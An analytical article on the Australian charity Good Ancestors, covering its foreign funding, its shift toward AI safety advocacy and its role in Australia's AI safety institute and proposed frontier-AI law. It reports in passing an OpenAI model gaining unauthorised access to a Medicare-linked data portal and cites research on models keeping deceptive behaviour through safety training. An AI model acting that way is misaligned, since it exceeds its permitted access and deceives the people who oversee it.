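In the 2025 appeal, Good Ancestors said it did not want more than half its funding to come from a single donor. It told small donors that each dollar they gave therefore "unlocks" more from larger funders. Under that limit, a large donor can give only as much as everyone else combined, so each extra dollar from a small donor lets the large donor give one more. This works only if the large donor would give more without the limit.

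The charity has probably not met its own target, based on the published figures. Grants with known amounts from 2024 and 2025 total US$883,000, and Open Philanthropy gave about two-thirds of that. Other donors would have had to give US$281,000 more to bring Open Philanthropy's share down to half.

The result is closer for 2025 alone. If Tallinn's grant, that year's ACX grant and half the Open Philanthropy money count towards 2025, Open Philanthropy's share is about 55%, and another US$55,000 from elsewhere would have been enough to change the result. The British funding might have covered that, as might private supporters such as Pip Foweraker, who mentioned a private donation in a comment under the appeal. We can't tell without later accounts.

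All the named institutional donors are foreign. Good Ancestors blamed charity law, the lack of major philanthropy in Australia, and the habits of international funders, most of which concentrate on the United States, or sometimes on Britain and the European Union. The Manifund regrantor had made a similar point about where donors live. Both had an interest in the argument, since Good Ancestors was raising funds and the regrantor was justifying a grant, but the list of funders is consistent with it.

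Foreign funding is also a political weakness. Sadler has argued that Australia should not rely on other countries for expertise in AI safety. An opponent could ask why a charity that makes this argument relies on American and British money. The charity can reply that Australians run it and that Australian donors have been free to fund it, but a large domestic donor would strengthen its position.

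The limit on any one donor's share also does little about the links between donors. Alexander runs ACX Grants and sat on the panel that advised Tallinn. In the same 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed US$424,000 for Global Shield and US$113,000 for ALLFED, and sent several other grants through Ashgro. Sadler has a board or advisory seat at Global Shield, ALLFED and Ashgro. If one of these funders lost confidence in Good Ancestors, the others would probably hear about it, and a scandal or a change of fashion within effective altruism could affect several of them at once.

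The charity was more secure in 2025 than in 2023. It told donors that its work would continue without their support, but with less capacity and with key staff spending more time on fundraising. The Open Philanthropy funding runs out in December 2026 if it began when it was awarded.

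## How the focus moved from disasters and pandemics to AI safety

When Good Ancestors started, its concerns included AI, disaster funding, pandemics and tax law. By 2025, AI took up about 80% of the charity's effort. Good Ancestors hasn't published a breakdown for earlier years, so the best guide to the change is what it asked governments to do and when.

### Disasters, pandemics and tax

The disaster-funding bill of 2022 created a process for spending A$200 million a year on natural disaster resilience and risk reduction. Good Ancestors argued that catastrophic disasters had historically been neglected and asked for the bill to explicitly account for them. There is a good case for this, since a fund that follows recent losses will favour floods and bushfires over a rarer event that could kill far more people.

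Parliament passed the bill later that year, but the act still describes the fund's purpose in terms of natural disasters. If the charity won any change, it was in the rules that sit under the act. In 2025 it claimed to have changed a fund's rules without naming the fund, though it probably meant this one. Good Ancestors offered no document or official's statement linking the change to its lobbying. Even a rule that allows grants for catastrophic risks doesn't guarantee any, and the fund has mostly paid for protection against familiar hazards.

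There is less evidence that Good Ancestors influenced pandemic policy. It says it coordinated calls among public health leaders on pandemic prevention, lab safety and engineered pandemics, but neither its 2025 appeal nor the 2024 grant text names a decision that resulted. The largest change of the period was a national centre for disease control, which the government would probably have built anyway, since Labor had promised it before winning office in 2022.

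The tax recommendations that Good Ancestors claimed to have secured covered animal welfare as well as catastrophic risk. They presumably came at least partly from the Productivity Commission's inquiry into philanthropy, which in 2024 recommended opening deductible gift recipient status to most kinds of charity. The Commission had recommended a similar change in 2010, long before Good Ancestors existed, and much of the charity sector wanted it, but successive governments had not adopted it. Good Ancestors was therefore supporting an existing proposal, though it may have drawn attention to causes that the Commission would otherwise have overlooked.

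### The 2023 consultation on AI

In mid-2023 the industry minister, Ed Husic, and his department asked for views on "safe and responsible AI". After reading the government's papers, Good Ancestors feared that ministers might be disregarding catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit, according to its *Safe and Responsible AI*. The charity made five requests, and by late 2026 the government had at least partly met most of them.

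| Request in 2023 | What the government had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge potential catastrophic and existential risks from AI | Signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised the potential for catastrophic harm |
| Manage present harms, worse versions of them, and new dangers such as "rogue AIs" | Adopted an approach with two "horizons", everyday harms and frontier risks |
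| Lead and take part in international efforts | Signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and agreements with the British and Canadian institutes |
| Fund safety research, an Australian AI lab and expertise in government | Opened an AI safety institute |
| Hold people legally accountable for harm that AI causes | Proposed safety standards, a regulator and penalties |

The two horizons and the agreements with Britain and Canada come from a July 2026 speech by Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, in *AI Safety Forum*. The proposals in the last row date from November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

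The match is close, but the requests were broad, and any government that took AI safety seriously would have met some of them. The department also received more than 500 submissions, many calling for stronger safeguards.

Good Ancestors helped with some of the other submissions. It ran workshops across Australia and online to help members of the public write their own, providing research and help with drafting. The charity described this as empowering people to take part in democracy. Campaign groups of all kinds do the same, but it means officials can't treat each submission as independent evidence of public concern.

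The charity also supported Australians for AI Safety, which told Husic in an open letter that the economic potential of advanced AI depended on making it ethical. Sadler was a spokesperson and gave radio interviews. He was pessimistic about the government at the time, writing that if nothing changed, Australia was "essentially certain" to be a sceptical voice in international negotiations on AI.

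That November, Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global summit on AI safety. Sadler wrote afterwards that it was "probably only a marginal overstatement" to call the earlier political environment actively hostile to AI safety. He was certain that the community's work had helped make the subject normal for senior decision-makers, and thought it might have shaped Australia's conduct at the summit. He admitted that it was hard to know what would have happened without that work. But 28 countries signed, including the United States, Britain and China, and Australia would have needed a strong reason to refuse, so the summit alone is enough to explain its signature.

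### Biosecurity becomes part of the AI case

Much of *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, Good Ancestors Policy's October 2023 submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, is about engineered diseases. The charity argued that cheaper biotechnology and better AI would together give terrorists capabilities that only advanced laboratories once had. It cited an exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and obtained information about potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots had helped.

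Good Ancestors proposed a modest remedy, asking the federal government to use the import permits it already requires for synthetic DNA to make foreign laboratories screen every order. The charity repeated the request to a federal Senate inquiry in 2024, according to Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, so the government had evidently not yet granted it.

Other requests to New South Wales were far more ambitious. The charity wanted the state to ban new frontier models (the most advanced ones) unless developers could show that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely. No developer could have shown that in 2023, and a single state would have struggled to enforce the ban. The argument behind the proposal was better. Governments usually judge AI by its use, so a system that screens job applicants counts as riskier than one that recommends films. Because a general-purpose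 model can help a student or a terrorist, Good Ancestors wanted a "second axis" for dangers in the system itself.

In November 2024, the Senate committee similarly recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI that would cover general-purpose models. Good Ancestors was among the many who had given evidence. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026, after it had decided against a standalone law.

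### The 2025 election and the AI Safety Institute

By January 2025, Good Ancestors was using the government's economic goals to argue for AI safety. In its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, it asked Treasury for A$8–50 million a year for an AI safety institute. It said AI adoption could be worth A$45–600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, but that distrust was holding adoption back. It reported that 69% of Australians were apprehensive about the safety of AI, the highest share in the world. It argued that a public body that tested AI systems would give people more reason to trust them, and that Australia could also sell testing and assurance services abroad, building on its experience in mining safety and aviation standards.

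The charity put the cost at no more than about 0.1% of the yearly benefit. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is too favourable to the proposal because it sets the institute's whole budget against gains that would have many other causes. The relevant figure is the extra adoption the institute would cause, which is much harder to estimate.

Good Ancestors spent months coordinating the Australians for AI Safety election campaign, which began in March. It reduced the long lists of demands made in 2023 to two: an institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk systems. Experts and members of the public signed an open letter. A scorecard showed where the candidates in each electorate stood, and voters could use the website to write to candidates who hadn't answered.

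The organisers saw about a 40% chance that neither side would win a majority, which would have given independents and small parties bargaining power, but Labor won easily. According to Good Ancestors' *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, tens of thousands of Australians had used the scorecard. Even 90,000 users would have been half of 1% of the about 18 million people enrolled to vote. The scorecard may have had more effect by making candidates take a position than by reaching voters.

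After the election, Good Ancestors published a white paper on AI policy for 2025 to 2028 and urged the new industry ministers to act. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Good Ancestors repeated both demands in *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit*.

On 25 November 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler said it "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" by the hundreds of people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. Crediting a movement is more plausible than crediting one small charity, but the same press release gives reasons to doubt his claim. The Business Council of Australia, the Tech Policy Design Institute, Electronic Frontiers Australia and youth groups had also called for an institute.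 The Business Council represents the country's largest companies, and its support probably did more than the campaign to reassure a government worried about the economy.

The Seoul Declaration was another cause, since it made the lack of an institute embarrassing. Good Ancestors probably made the embarrassment harder to ignore by often raising the issue in public, which could have affected the timing of the decision without being the reason for it.

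The institute started small, with A$29.9 million from the government's National AI Plan, published that December. If that covers the usual four years of an Australian budget measure, it comes to about A$7.5 million a year, slightly less than the minimum Good Ancestors had asked for. Britain's institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Australians for AI Safety.

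### Why AI took over

Good Ancestors has not directly explained the 80% figure. The clearest reason it has given for concentrating on AI is urgency. In the 2025 appeal, it said that policy windows were relatively short "given AI timelines and the pace of policy change". In the article that Open Forum reprinted, Sadler wrote that transformative AI could realistically arrive within the next term of government, though experts disagreed about the timing, and that Australia was quickly running out of time to influence it. Someone who believes this would put AI first even if they thought pandemics were just as dangerous.

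AI also gave the charity many opportunities to contribute to policy. A review of consumer law followed the 2023 consultation and the Senate inquiry. Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* called for developers to bear the risks of their systems instead of passing them to Australian businesses. In October 2024, a parliamentary committee began examining a package of cybersecurity bills. Good Ancestors' *Cyber Security Legislative Package* warned that AI would dramatically increase what attackers could do. *Horizon 2*, the charity's August 2025 submission on the national cybersecurity strategy, made a similar case.

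The influence of funders on this shift can only be inferred. Their money probably helped an existing interest in AI grow, partly by paying for more staff. Good Ancestors was already asking for a national AI lab in 2023, before any of the large grants whose dates are known. Its funders did give it an incentive to do more on AI, since Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn are both major donors to AI safety and the British institute paid specifically for work on AI risks.

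The charity was still doing other work in 2025. Besides its work on public health, it had worked with an Australian university to compare global catastrophic risks with traditional hazards. The 80% figure may also overstate the move away from pandemics, because DNA screening could count as work on either pandemics or AI safety.

### Work in 2026

Good Ancestors tried to influence what kind of body the planned Australia's AI Safety Institute would be. In late 2025 it surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that January that they were excited about the institute but warned that too much red tape could keep the best people from joining. The worry was understandable because the institute is inside the public service, as part of the industry department, according to its *About us* page.

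By July the institute was testing frontier models, Charlton said, and had hired people from Britain's institute and Google DeepMind. Paul Salmon, an academic who had signed the 2025 open letter, was joining to lead its research on safety science. His appointment shows that the institute was recruiting from the same group of experts as the campaign, but he was an obvious candidate regardless of the letter. Charlton also argued that a lack of public trust was the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI. Good Ancestors had made a similar argument to Treasury, and the Tech Council and others had been making it too.

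The charity had meanwhile turned to security law. After the National AI Plan, it wrote *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, which asked the government to extend the critical infrastructure law to AI. That law already requires owners of assets such as power grids and ports to report serious cyber incidents. In another 2026 submission, on ministers' powers to issue directions, Good Ancestors cited research on models that keep deceptive behaviour through safety training. It was also one of many civil society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Charlton quoted in his speech.

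The charity's role in the year's biggest developments is much less clear. Parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August. *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026) described it as the Opposition's initiative. In September OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a law that would require frontier AI companies to accept independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly.

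This met much of Good Ancestors' demand, made since at least 2025, for mandatory guardrails, and the incident vindicated its warnings about AI and cybersecurity. But the government had decided against a standalone AI law only 11 months earlier, and the breach is the most obvious reason it changed course. Advocates can reply that a crisis helps only if someone has already worked out what to do, which is the theory behind waiting for a policy window. Testing that reply would require knowing whose proposals officials were reading in September and October.

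### Criticism of its priorities and tactics

People who work on discrimination, surveillance and scams often object that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Good Ancestors has tried to address both. Its 2023 submission covered misinformation and algorithmic bias as well as rogue AI, and its work on consumer law concerned ordinary products. A small institute has to choose, though. In the press release welcoming the institute, Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher, said it must focus on risks likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland pointed out that other parts of government already dealt with current risks. That division of labour is fair only if those agencies have the money and expertise to do their jobs well.

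Others think the government's response has been too weak. Hunter Jay, who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, had also asked for an institute in early 2024. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he welcomed the government's response but complained that the government was ignoring the two most important categories of risk. After Charlton's speech, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) called for more ambition. Neither criticised Good Ancestors, but both are relevant to Sadler's judgement that an institute was the easier demand to win.

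The Medicare breach showed the limits of winning only that demand. The institute can test models and advise regulators, but it isn't a regulator itself, and the government did not hear about the breach for about three months. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora, a software engineering academic at Monash University, said that relying on companies to report on themselves was what had failed. Good Ancestors can fairly say that it had asked for binding rules all along. Arora also wanted developers to document what each AI agent may do without human approval, and his colleague Geoff Webb wanted the law to make clear that creators and deployers are responsible for what their systems do. Good Ancestors had asked for something close to Webb's proposal in 2023, but the measures Albanese announced did not include it.
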